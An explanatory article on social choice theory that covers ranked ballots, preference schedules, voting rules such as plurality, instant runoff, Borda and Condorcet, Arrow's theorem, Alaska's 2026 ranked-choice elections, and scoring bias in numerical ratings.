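# Ranked ballots and preference schedules as inputs to social choice

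## What a ranked ballot records

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can reach one decision from its members' separate preferences. The group might be an electorate, a hiring committee or some friends looking for a restaurant. Economists, political scientists, mathematicians and philosophers all work on the problem, and most of them start with a model in which each member ranks the options from best to worst and a rule determines the winner from the rankings. The options, called alternatives, can be candidates, policies or holiday destinations, and in recent work they are often answers written by an AI system.

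Taylor, in *Social Choice and the Mathematics of Manipulation*, imagines a university department of ten people who have interviewed five finalists for one job. Each member could write down a single name, or several names if several finalists seem acceptable. A ranked ballot asks each member to put all five in order, perhaps with ties. If the favourite turns the job down, the department can see from the ranked ballots whom each member wanted next, which it could not learn from ballots with only one name.

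### Preference, indifference and two assumptions

A ranked ballot presupposes a model of how a person compares alternatives. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1950, set out the version that most later work has followed. A person considers the alternatives two at a time and, for each pair x and y, reaches exactly one of three verdicts: x is better, y is better, or the two are equally good. The first two verdicts express strict preference, and the third expresses indifference.

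Arrow found it easier to work with one relation than with two, so he took "preferred or indifferent" as basic. The usual name for it today is weak preference, and x R y means that the person finds x at least as good as y. The other relations follow from it. A person strictly prefers x to y, written x P y, when x R y holds and y R x does not. A person is indifferent between them, written x I y, when both hold. Arrow then made two assumptions about R:

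- Completeness: for all x and y, x R y or y R x (or both).
- Transitivity: for all x, y and z, if x R y and y R z, then x R z.

Completeness means that the person can compare any two alternatives, even if the comparison ends in a tie. Transitivity means, for example, that someone who finds tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as cocoa, also finds tea at least as good as cocoa. Arrow calls a relation with both properties a weak ordering, "weak" because it allows ties. A strict ranking is a weak ordering without ties.

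The second assumption, transitivity, concerns only R, but it also holds for strict preference. Suppose someone strictly prefers x to y and y to z, but does not strictly prefer x to z. Then z R x, by completeness. Since x R y, transitivity gives z R y, which contradicts the strict preference for y over z. A similar argument shows that indifference is transitive.

Arrow's definition of strict preference also relies on completeness. He defined x P y as "not y R x", which is equivalent to the longer definition, "x R y and not y R x", as long as the person can compare every pair of alternatives. If a person cannot compare x and y, neither x R y nor y R x holds, so Arrow's definition implies that the person strictly prefers each to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the longer definition, which avoids this result.

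### Why one list needs both

For a finite set of alternatives, a person's preferences can be written as a single list, with the best at the top and ties on the same line, if and only if they are complete and transitive. To build the list, we compare any two alternatives and keep one that is at least as good as the other. We compare that one with a third alternative in the same way, then a fourth, until none remain. Completeness ensures that every comparison has a result. Transitivity ensures that the alternative we end up with is at least as good as all the others, including those it was never directly compared with. It goes on the top line, together with any the person finds equally good. We then repeat the process with the remaining alternatives to fill in the lines below.

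Without completeness, the procedure can stall at the first step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be preferable to the extinction of the giant panda. A list can put the two outcomes on different lines or on the same line, and neither fits. The same line would record indifference, which differs from being unable to compare them. If this person were truly indifferent, any small improvement to one outcome should make it preferable. But if one minor pyramid survived, most people who could not rank the outcomes before would still be unable to. Theorists call this condition incomparability.

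Transitivity can fail even when completeness holds. In an example that the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher George Schumm, a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and the other balls seem equally good. In the same way, the buyer prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. The buyer has a preference between every two boxes, but whichever box goes at the top of the list, the buyer prefers another one to it.

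Even with ties allowed, a ranked list can't record some patterns of indifference. In Taylor's department, applicant B may or may not bring a large research grant. A member might be indifferent between applicant C and B with the grant, and also between C and B without it, but clearly prefer B with the grant to B without it. On a single list, C would have to share a line with both versions of B, which belong on different lines.

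Voters with incomplete or intransitive preferences cannot record them on a ranked ballot. A form that asks for a first, second and third choice produces a complete and transitive order whatever the voter had in mind, so the rankings are no evidence that voters' preferences are complete and transitive. Researchers have to test that separately. One can also treat completeness and transitivity as a standard for good decisions and leave open how people actually behave. The textbook chapter *Transitivity and Completeness* illustrates the distinction with a customer who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla, and vanilla to strawberry. This customer is a counterexample if the assumptions are meant to describe people, but merely irrational if they are meant as a standard.

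### Counting the possible rankings

With m alternatives there are m choices for first place, m − 1 for second, and so on, which makes m! strict rankings. Each alternative forms a pair with m − 1 others, and counting every pair once gives m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The last column below shows how many different sets of answers a person could give if asked about every pair separately, with no ties.

| Alternatives | Strict rankings | Pairs | Possible sets of pairwise answers |
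|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 45 | about 35 trillion |

The gap between the second and last columns measures how much transitivity rules out. With three alternatives, it excludes only the two cyclic sets of answers out of eight. With ten, roughly one set in ten million corresponds to a ranking. If ties are allowed, three alternatives have 13 possible orders: six strict rankings, three with a tie at the top, three with a tie at the bottom, and one in which all three are tied.

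A ranking determines how a person compares each pair of alternatives, and as Arrow observed, the ranking can be recovered from those comparisons if they are consistent. The ranking also determines what the person would choose if only some of the alternatives were available.

### From ten ballots to a schedule

Lippman, in *Preference Schedules*, uses a vacation club with ten members who must choose between Anaheim (A), Hawaii (H) and Orlando (O). Their ballots are:

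| | Bob | Ann | Marv | Alice | Eve | Omar | Lupe | Dave | Tish | Jim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | A | O | H | A | O | H | O | H | A |
| 2nd | O | H | H | A | H | H | A | H | A | H |
| 3rd | H | O | A | O | O | A | O | A | O | O |

Ann, Eve and Jim gave the same ranking. So did Marv, Omar and Dave, and so did Alice, Lupe and Tish. Only Bob's is unique. Merging identical ballots and writing the number of voters at the head of each column gives the preference schedule:

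| | 1 voter | 3 voters | 3 voters | 3 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Anaheim | Anaheim | Orlando | Hawaii |
| 2nd | Orlando | Hawaii | Hawaii | Anaheim |
| 3rd | Hawaii | Orlando | Anaheim | Orlando |

The numbers along the top add up to ten, which helps confirm that no ballot is missing. Two of the six possible rankings, Hawaii–Orlando–Anaheim and Orlando–Anaheim–Hawaii, have no column because nobody submitted them.

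From the schedule one can work out how any two destinations compare. Take Hawaii and Anaheim. Hawaii is higher in the last two columns, which hold 3 + 3 = 6 voters, and Anaheim is higher in the first two, which hold 1 + 3 = 4. Hawaii is above Orlando in the second and fourth columns, again 6 voters against 4. Anaheim is above Orlando everywhere except the third column, so it wins by 7 to 3. Collected in a pairwise table, where each cell counts the voters who prefer the row to the column, the results are:

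| | over Anaheim | over Hawaii | over Orlando |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaheim | – | 4 | 7 |
| Hawaii | 6 | – | 6 |
| Orlando | 3 | 4 | – |

Each step from ballots to schedule to pairwise table loses information. The schedule omits voters' names, so all 16,800 ways of assigning these ten ballots to ten named members produce the same schedule. The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) therefore distinguishes a schedule from a profile in the strict sense, which specifies a ballot for each voter. For most purposes this loss is harmless, even welcome, since the result of a rule that treats voters equally should not depend on who cast which ballot.

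The pairwise table loses more information. Suppose the club had instead submitted two ballots for Anaheim–Orlando–Hawaii, two for Anaheim–Hawaii–Orlando, two for Orlando–Hawaii–Anaheim, three for Hawaii–Anaheim–Orlando and one for Hawaii–Orlando–Anaheim. Every number in the pairwise table would be the same, but Hawaii would have four first choices instead of three, and Orlando two instead of three. Someone with only the pairwise table could not tell which set of ballots the club had submitted.

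Ranked ballots don't record how strongly voters feel or why. Ann might long for Anaheim and hardly care about the other two destinations, while Eve might find Anaheim and Hawaii nearly equal and dread Orlando, yet both are counted in the same column of the schedule. Jim might be there too because of cheap flights. The economist Hervé Moulin points out in *Voting and Social Choice* that a preference ordering leaves out intensity on purpose, because if strength of feeling counted, a few fanatics, or people pretending to be fanatics, could outweigh a calm majority. A schedule also doesn't show whether voters were sincere, since anyone can rank a destination low to try to make it lose.

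### Four terms for picking a winner

The club's destination can depend on the voting rule as well as the preference schedule. A handful of rules come up constantly.

Under plurality, the alternative with the most first choices wins. Instant runoff also counts first choices, but it removes the alternative with the fewest, transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining choice, and repeats until one alternative has more than half. The Borda count gives points by rank, and the highest total wins. With three alternatives, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in pairwise majority comparisons, as Hawaii does in the club. Some schedules have no Condorcet winner, so the term does not name a complete rule as the other three do.

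These can disagree sharply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Candidate A wins under plurality with 8 first choices, although 13 of the 21 voters rank A last. Under instant runoff, D is eliminated first, with no first choices, and C second, with 6. C's ballots then transfer to B, who wins with 13. The Borda count also elects B, with 44 points to 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D. But C is the Condorcet winner, beating A 13 to 8, B 11 to 10 and D 14 to 7.

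This is partly because the rules use different information from the same ballots. Plurality uses only the first choices. A Condorcet winner can be found from the winner of each pair. The Borda count also requires the margins, but nothing beyond the pairwise table, because a candidate's Borda score equals their total votes across all pairings (for B, 13 + 10 + 21 = 44). Instant runoff requires the rankings themselves, since a ballot may move to a lower choice several times.

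### A majority that runs in a circle

A schedule can lack a Condorcet winner even when every voter is perfectly consistent. Three voters are enough to show it. Arrow's illustration has a community choosing between disarmament, cold war and hot war. With A, B and C for the three policies, the ballots are:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | B | C |
| 2nd | B | C | A |
| 3rd | C | A | B |

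Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. If the majority's preferences were transitive, the majority would also prefer A to C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Theorists call this a majority cycle. Each voter has a complete and transitive order, and a majority prefers one alternative in every pair, but the majority's preferences can't be combined into a single ranking. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same other alternative. That share can be higher in larger groups. With ten voters and ten alternatives arranged in the same rotating pattern, for every possible winner there is another alternative that nine of the ten voters prefer.

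Hawaii is the Condorcet winner when all ten members of the vacation club vote, but if Ann, Eve and Jim miss the meeting, the majority preferences form a cycle. The seven remaining members prefer Anaheim to Orlando by 4 to 3, Orlando to Hawaii by 4 to 3, and Hawaii to Anaheim by 6 to 1. According to Moulin, when three groups of voters hold rankings that are rotations of one another, a cycle appears if each pair of groups outnumbers the third. The groups here have 1, 3 and 3 members, so they meet this condition.

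How often cycles occur depends on voters' preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles should be common in large electorates if every combination of ballots is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that cycles cannot occur among an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the alternatives lie along one line, such as a scale of tax rates, and each voter likes an alternative less the further it is from their ideal.

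### Borda, Condorcet and Arrow

The French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda presented his points method to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770, but it did not appear in print until 1784. The Marquis de Condorcet, who knew of Borda's proposal, argued for pairwise majorities in a 1785 essay that also described the cycle. Both methods had medieval forerunners. Ramon Llull proposed pairwise contests in the thirteenth century, and Nicholas of Cusa described a version of Borda's count in 1433. The Academy elected its members by Borda's method until 1800, when a new member, Napoleon Bonaparte, attacked it. Suzumura (2002), in the *Introduction* to a handbook of the field, describes how economists came to use rankings for a different reason. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others denied that anyone could objectively compare one person's satisfaction with another's, which left economists with little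 more than the order in which each person placed the options. Arrow brought the two traditions together in 1950. He assumed that each person had a complete and transitive ordering, and asked whether any method could turn all of these into a complete and transitive ordering for society. He showed that no method can do so while also meeting a few reasonable-looking conditions. The set of individual orderings has been the standard input to social choice ever since.

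## Choosing between a single-choice ballot and a ranked ballot

In most of the English-speaking world, voters in public elections mark one name rather than ranking the candidates, and officials count the marks by plurality. If voters mark their real favourites, a single-choice ballot records only the first choice from each voter's ranking. Whoever designs a vote has to decide whether the lower choices are worth the effort of collecting.

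### What first choices leave open

With single-choice ballots, the vacation club would have counted four votes for Anaheim, three for Orlando and three for Hawaii, and booked Anaheim. XYZ Homework's *Math in Society*, an online textbook, points out that this is a problem because most members would rather go to Hawaii than to Anaheim. Hawaii is the club's Condorcet winner, but no one can tell that from the totals 4, 3 and 3. The table below gives three schedules with those same totals, starting with the club's own.

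| Ranking | Club's schedule | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaheim, Orlando, Hawaii | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Anaheim, Hawaii, Orlando | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Orlando, Anaheim, Hawaii | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Orlando, Hawaii, Anaheim | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Hawaii, Anaheim, Orlando | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hawaii, Orlando, Anaheim | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Condorcet winner** | Hawaii | Anaheim | Orlando |

Schedule 2 differs from the club's schedule only in the second and third choices of the three Orlando voters, but in Schedule 2 Anaheim beats each rival 7 to 3.

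The totals fit 80 different schedules. The four Anaheim voters can divide between the two possible orders of the other destinations in five ways, and the three Orlando voters and three Hawaii voters in four ways each, which gives 5 × 4 × 4. Anaheim is the Condorcet winner in 20 of these schedules, Hawaii in 8 and Orlando in 8. The other 44 have no Condorcet winner, 8 because of a cycle and 36 because of a tied pair. Since the totals are the same in all 80, nobody can work out from them which schedule the club had.

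When more than half the voters rank one alternative first, first choices alone are enough to establish that it wins each of its pairwise comparisons. If six of the ten members had ranked Anaheim first, it would have beaten both other destinations regardless of the lower rankings.

### How a vote splits

Single-choice ballots are especially unreliable when two alternatives appeal to the same people. The American Mathematical Society (AMS) gives the example of a group in which most people want to go somewhere warm, but the South Pole gets the most votes and six people are disappointed. Suppose the group has eleven members. In a vote between Fiji and the South Pole, the six who want warmth choose Fiji, which wins by 6 to 5. If Tahiti is added and two of the six prefer it to Fiji, the South Pole wins with 5 votes to Fiji's 4 and Tahiti's 2, even though all six rank the South Pole last.

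| | Without Tahiti | With Tahiti |
|---|---|---|
| South Pole | 5 | 5 |
| Fiji | 6 | 4 |
| Tahiti | – | 2 |

The South Pole now wins because of vote splitting, although nobody has changed their mind about it. Tahiti is a spoiler, which *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) defines as a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner.

Tahiti's two supporters might anticipate this and vote for Fiji. That would correct the result, but the ballots would no longer record even the voters' favourites. According to *A voting theory primer for rationalists*, an essay by a campaigner for voting reform, vote splitting encourages this kind of dishonesty and in extreme cases leaves two parties dominant.

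With ranked ballots, the two voters can put Tahiti first and Fiji second. Instant runoff eliminates Tahiti and transfers both ballots to Fiji, which wins 6 to 5. But if both voters rank only Tahiti, the South Pole wins 5 to 4.

Instant runoff does not prevent every spoiler. It works well when a minor candidate is eliminated early, but a stronger candidate can outlast someone who would have beaten the eventual winner head-to-head, as Sarah Palin did in Alaska's 2022 special House election. *A Mathematical Analysis* identifies only two earlier documented cases of this in American instant-runoff elections.

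### Two Dan Sullivans

Alaska has used ranked ballots and instant runoff in its general elections since 2022. Voters pick one candidate in an open primary, and the top four advance to the general election. In 2026, two of the four candidates for the U.S. Senate were named Dan Sullivan. One was the Republican incumbent, and the other was a retired teacher from Petersburg. The New York Times reported that people working with Democrat Mary Peltola's campaign were involved in recruiting the teacher as a spoiler. Her campaign denied it.

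Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, reports that the state's elections director removed the teacher from the ballot in June and the courts reversed the decision. The ballot listed "Dan S. Sullivan", with his party and his status as incumbent, and "Daniel J. Sullivan Jr.", with no party label. A voter who still couldn't tell them apart would have had to guess on a single-choice ballot. In WXXI News' *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries* (2026), defenders of Alaska's system pointed out that voters could rank both Sullivans and leave Peltola off. Such a ballot would end up counting for whichever Sullivan stayed in the race longer.

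Hanson (2026), in *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*, reports certified totals of 144,583 first choices for Peltola, 132,022 for the senator and 4,767 for the teacher. The Nome Nugget's *Alaska certifies midterm election, Sullivan concedes Senate race* gives their shares as 50.14%, 45.78% and 1.65%, with 2.12% for the fourth candidate, Republican Gerald Heikes. Alaska's rules end the count when a candidate has a majority in the first round, so officials did not need to transfer any ballots. Peltola would have won even if every ballot for the teacher and Heikes had passed to the senator, because the three had only 49.55% between them.

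She cleared the halfway mark by only about 400 votes, though. The day after the election, second choices had looked likely to matter, because Peltola led by 626 first choices but had less than half. An analysis in the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Ranked choice voting may help Republican US Sen. Dan Sullivan, analysis finds* (2026) used the ballots scanned by then and estimated that transfers would bring the senator 2,728 votes and Peltola 1,868. That net gain of 860 would have overturned her lead. Later batches of ballots favoured Peltola. By mid-November, reporters who ran their own ranked count had her winning by nearly four points, according to *Where does ranked choice voting leave Peltola and other candidates?* (2026) from KYUK, an Alaskan public radio station.

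The rankings also helped check a political claim. President Trump said that the senator would have won if the teacher's votes had been added to his own. The certified totals rule that out, since the two Sullivans together had fewer votes than Peltola. Adding the votes together also assumes that the teacher's voters preferred the senator to Peltola, which nobody could have checked with single-choice ballots. Alaska publishes an anonymous record of each scanned ballot. Using a version released shortly before certification, *Did the "second Dan Sullivan" affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?* (Hutchinson, 2026) found that 34% of the teacher's voters ranked Peltola above the senator, 23% ranked the senator above Peltola, and 43% ranked neither. Hutchinson writes for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked voting, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

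The political scientist Charles Stewart examined an early batch of the same records in *A Quick Look at the First Ranked Ballots from Alaska* (2026) and concluded that there was perhaps some minor confusion, but too little to change the outcome. The 43% are hard to interpret because someone who mistook the teacher for the senator and ranked nobody else leaves the same ballot as someone who disliked both leading candidates.

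In the U.S. House race on the same day, unused rankings may have mattered more. Eric Hafner, a Democrat serving a prison sentence in New York, received 22,734 first-choice votes. The Republican, Nick Begich, led Bill Hill, an independent with Democratic backing, by 16,503 votes in the first round and went on to win. KYUK reported that nearly half of Hafner's voters ranked Hill next, but more than 45% ranked nobody else.

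### The case for a single choice

Alaskans also voted that day on Ballot Measure 2, which would have brought back party primaries and single-choice general elections. According to The Nome Nugget, 53.82% voted against it. A similar proposal had failed by 743 votes in 2024. KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* (2026) reports that supporters of repeal called the system confusing and prone to gaming. They cited a Democrat who withdrew from the governor's race after coming second in the primary, and the fact that Hafner and the teacher were on the November ballot. Those examples concern the top-four primary more than ranking.

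A better argument for the single-choice ballot is that it is quicker to fill in. A voter who compares ten alternatives two at a time needs nine comparisons to find a favourite, but may need 22 or more to rank them all. This is because there are 3,628,800 possible rankings, and each comparison at best halves the number remaining.

A single-choice ballot is also easier for voters who know little about the candidates, because they need an opinion on only one. A long ranking may contain guesses, and instant runoff gives a guess in third place the same weight as a carefully considered first choice. Alaska avoids much of this problem by letting voters rank as few candidates as they like, but some ballots then drop out before the final round.

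Single-choice ballots are also easier to count. Each precinct reports one number per candidate, and the state adds them up. With four candidates, that means 4 numbers from each precinct. Instant runoff with full rankings needs up to 24, one for each possible ranking, unless precincts wait to hear after each round which candidate has been eliminated. Most of the delay in Alaska comes from waiting for late ballots, since a few of them could change the order of elimination. In 2022 the state waited 15 days and then finished the ranked count in about 11 minutes, according to the Kodiak Daily Mirror's *Ranked choice leads Peltola, Murkowski to victory*. Part of the difficulty comes from instant runoff rather than from ranked ballots themselves. For the Borda count or a Condorcet winner, each precinct could report its pairwise table, which has 12 numbers for four candidates.

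Observers can check piles of single-choice ballots by eye, but they need software to check Alaska's ranked count. On its *Election Results* (2026) page, the Alaska Division of Elections offers the ballot record so that voters can confirm the results, but warns that it can't help anyone analyse the record. The file also omits ballots that officials counted only by hand. The reporters who ran their own count had no access to the state's software and needed experts' help to copy its settings. These obstacles make a ranked count harder to audit, but they are not evidence that ranked counts go wrong more often.

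### Do voters understand ranked ballots?

In a survey of 800 registered Alaskan voters after the November 2022 election, 79% thought ranking was "simple" and 92% had received instructions on how to do it, the Kodiak Daily Mirror reported. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so chance can't account for that majority. However, Alaskans for Better Elections, a group that supports the system, sponsored the survey. Respondents were also judging their own understanding, and someone can find a ballot simple to fill in without knowing how the votes transfer.

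In Alaska's 2026 race for governor, three Republicans ran against one Democrat, and the Republicans urged their supporters to rank all three. In roughly the first 204,000 ballots, 56% of voters who put a Republican first ranked all three, while about a third ranked only one candidate, according to KYUK's *4 interesting things we've learned from Alaska ballot data* (2026). Only about 70 voters tried to put both Dan Sullivans first. Among the teacher's voters, Hutchinson found that 73% of those who ranked Peltola above the senator put the Democrat first for governor, while 75% of those who ranked the senator above Peltola put a Republican first. If they had filled in the lower lines at random, the two groups would have voted much the same way for governor.

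The repeal votes are a rough measure of satisfaction. They covered far more people than any survey, but the question combined ranked ballots with open primaries and campaign disclosure rules, so a voter might have wanted to keep only one of the three. Money may also have affected the results. By late October 2026, the campaign against repeal had raised $10.4 million, and the main group supporting repeal had raised nearly $2.6 million.

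### The ballot and the counting rule

Much of the argument over "ranked choice voting" treats the choice of ballot and the choice of counting method as one decision. American officials and campaigners usually use the term to mean instant runoff, whereas *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) notes that social choice theorists use it for any election in which voters rank candidates. *A voting theory primer for rationalists* divides a voting method into two parts, the valid ways to fill in a ballot and the procedure that produces an outcome from the ballots.

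Switching to ranked ballots may not change the result if the counting rule stays the same. *Split Cycle* (2020), a paper that proposes a new counting rule, gives an example in which Florida collected ranked ballots in the 2000 presidential election. George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by about 500 votes, while Ralph Nader, whom most people considered closer to Al Gore, received far more than that. In this example, all of Nader's supporters rank Gore above Bush, but plurality still elects Bush because it counts only first choices.

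The winner from the vacation club's ten ranked ballots likewise depends on the counting method. Anaheim wins under plurality, just as it would with single-choice ballots. Hawaii wins the Borda count with 12 points to Anaheim's 11 and Orlando's 7. Under instant runoff, Hawaii and Orlando tie for last place with three first choices each. Hawaii wins if Orlando is eliminated, and Anaheim wins if Hawaii is eliminated. Alaska's rules would settle the tie by drawing lots.

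Instant runoff also ignores much of a ranking. In the early Alaskan data, nearly 30,000 of Peltola's voters ranked the teacher second, but those second choices would have counted only if Peltola had been eliminated. The Borda count would have used them, but under it a candidate with a majority of first choices can lose. Suppose 51 voters rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A. Candidate A wins under plurality and instant runoff, and is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count elects B by 149 points to 102.

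A group can count ranked ballots by plurality, but it can't recover rankings from single-choice ballots. A group that collects rankings should still announce the counting rule before anyone votes. If the eleven travellers rank their destinations knowing that only first choices will count, Tahiti's supporters have as much reason to rank Fiji first as they had to vote for it on a single-choice ballot.

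## How numerical scores depend on each person's use of the scale

Like a ranking, a score ballot records more than a first choice. Each person gives every alternative a number, say from 0 to 10, and the alternative with the highest total wins. Teachers and sports judges have long combined marks this way, and people who want to use the method in elections call it score voting, range voting or evaluative voting. Unlike rankings, scores can express how far apart two alternatives are. The main argument against them is that a score depends on how a person uses the scale as well as on what the person prefers. Scoring bias is the effect of these habits on the result.

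### Three judges and two winners

Suppose three judges score X and Y from 0 to 10:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Y wins, although two of the three judges prefer X. Now suppose the first two judges have the same preference as before but use the whole scale to express it:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
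| X | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

X now wins by 20 to 10, and no judge's ranking has changed.

Whether the first result was wrong depends on why the third judge gave a 0 and a 10. If X is a seafood restaurant and the judge is allergic to shellfish, those scores are fair, and the group should probably go to Y. But the judge may simply tend to give extreme scores, and the numbers would be the same. A group that counts rankings picks X in either case, so the judge's scoring habits can't distort the result, but the group also ignores the allergy.

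### Leniency and stretch

People can differ in their use of a scale in two ways that have different effects. Suppose a judge's score for an alternative x is

score = a + b × u(x),

where u(x) stands for how much the judge values x, and b is positive. The number a is the judge's leniency, which raises or lowers every score by the same amount. The number b is the stretch, which widens or narrows the gaps between scores.

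Leniency cancels out if every judge scores every alternative. Suppose two judges both think X deserves 7 and Y deserves 6, but the second adds 2 points to everything. X gets 7 + 9 = 16 and Y gets 6 + 8 = 14. Without the extra points the totals would be 14 and 12, so X leads by 2 in both cases. But if the first judge scores only X and the second scores only Y, X gets 7 and Y gets 8, so Y wins even though both judges think X is better. Large exams, grant competitions and projects that rate AI answers often divide the scoring like this.

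The cancellation also requires each judge's intended scores to fit within the scale. A lenient judge who would like to give 12 and 11 on a ten-point scale has to give 10 and 10, and the difference disappears.

A common correction for leniency is to subtract each judge's average from all of that judge's scores. This doesn't help in the example with divided work, because each judge gave only one score and both corrected scores are 0. It can work when each judge scores more alternatives and the batches are about equally good. If one examiner gets the best essays, the correction lowers their scores as if the examiner had been lenient. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, raise the same problem for surveys that compare countries. A high average may come from a habit of agreeing or from a strong opinion, and standardising the answers can remove both.

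Rankings don't solve the problem of dividing essays among judges either. A judge who sees only X has nothing to rank it against. If each judge ranks a separate batch, a judge's leniency doesn't affect the rankings, but we can't tell from them whether the best essay in one batch is better than the best in another.

Differences in stretch matter even when everyone scores everything, because b acts as a weight. In the first table above, the third judge puts 10 points between the alternatives and the other two put 1 point each, so the third judge outvotes them by 10 to 2. Stretch also matters when judges divide the work. If two judges would both give an average alternative 5, but one would give a very good alternative 9 and the other would give it 6, the very good alternative's score depends on which judge marks it.

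### What it takes to add scores

Rankings avoid both distortions because they stay the same under any increasing transformation of a person's scores, meaning any change that always gives a higher new score to a higher old one. Examples include adding 2 to each score and squaring scores from 0 to 10. Squaring turns the scores of the judge who gave 6 and 5 into 36 and 25, with X still first. The preference schedule stays the same even if each person's scores are transformed differently. A sum of scores can change, as the three judges show, so anyone who adds scores has to assume that a point from one person means the same as a point from another.

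Lionel Robbins, an economist whose doubts helped push the field towards rankings, argued in 1932 that no evidence could support such an assumption. Observers who disagree about whether someone prefers one thing to another can ask the person or watch what the person chooses, but asking two people will not settle which of them gets more satisfaction from something. Robbins accepted that people make these comparisons all the time, but thought they rested on convention or ethics rather than science. Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, quote Arrow's blunter view from 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", where a utility is a number for how much a person values something.

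Most people seem less strict about this than Arrow. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Bernheim, participants made decisions for groups of strangers and saw only how the members ranked the options. The researchers found strong signs that participants still tried to infer how strongly the members felt. Most of the participants' decisions fitted rules that, like the Borda count, give points for each rank. Borda defended equal steps between ranks because he saw no reason to think a voter placed the middle candidate nearer to the top one than to the bottom one. The Borda count therefore uses a numerical scale, but it imposes the same scale on everybody, so voters cannot differ in leniency or stretch.

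Following the economist Amartya Sen, theorists classify rules by what the rules assume an observer can compare between people. Each row below describes changes to people's scores that would lose no meaningful information, and gives a rule whose result those changes don't alter. The letters a and b are the leniency and stretch described above.

| What an observer can compare between people | Harmless changes to scores | A rule that survives them |
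|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and each person's scores show only an order | A different increasing transformation for each person | Any count of rankings |
| Nothing, but each person's scores also show relative gaps | A different a and b for each person | Sum of scores after rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1 |
| Gaps | A different a for each person, but one b for all | Sum of scores |
| Levels | The same increasing transformation for all | Highest median score |
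| Gaps and levels | The same a and b for all | Sum of scores, or highest median score |

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still applies to the second row, even though that row gives a rule more information than rankings do. One of Arrow's conditions is that society's choice between X and Y may depend only on what people think of X and Y. Suppose a judge gives X a 6 and Y a 5. With b = 10 and a = −50, those scores become 10 and 0, and with other values of a and b they can become any two numbers, as long as X stays ahead. A rule that has to give the same answer after every such change can't treat 6 and 5 differently from 10 and 0. It can use only the order in which each judge puts a pair, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

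To avoid Arrow's impossibility result, a rule must either compare utility between people or give up one of Arrow's other conditions. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even if an observer can compare both differences in utility and levels of utility between people, the remaining rules must ignore a range of questions about how benefits are distributed.

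Rescaling takes the second route. It gives each person's favourite a 1 and their least favourite a 0, and places everything else in between in proportion:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Theorists call this method of summing rescaled scores relative utilitarianism. Rescaling removes all differences in leniency and stretch between judges. With only X and Y, it turns every ballot into a 1 and a 0, so X wins by 2 to 1 however widely the judges spread their scores. It also treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for everyone, so the judge with the allergy counts for no more than the others.

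It also makes the choice between X and Y depend on what else is available. Return to the original scores and add a third alternative, Z, which the first two judges give 0 and the third gives 5. The rescaled scores are:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Y now wins. Nobody has changed their mind about X or Y, but with Z included, the first two judges' preference between them looks small. Z is a spoiler because it changes the winner despite finishing last. Adding up the raw scores would have avoided this, as long as the judges didn't change how they used the scale when Z appeared.

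### Ratings and rankings in surveys

How much this matters depends on how differently people use scales in practice. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985), compared ratings with rankings in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. *The Measurement of Values for Children* describes the experiment, in which respondents received one of three forms at random, each listing 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, good manners and curiosity. On two of the forms, respondents picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. On the third, they rated each quality on a five-point scale from "extremely important" to "not at all important".

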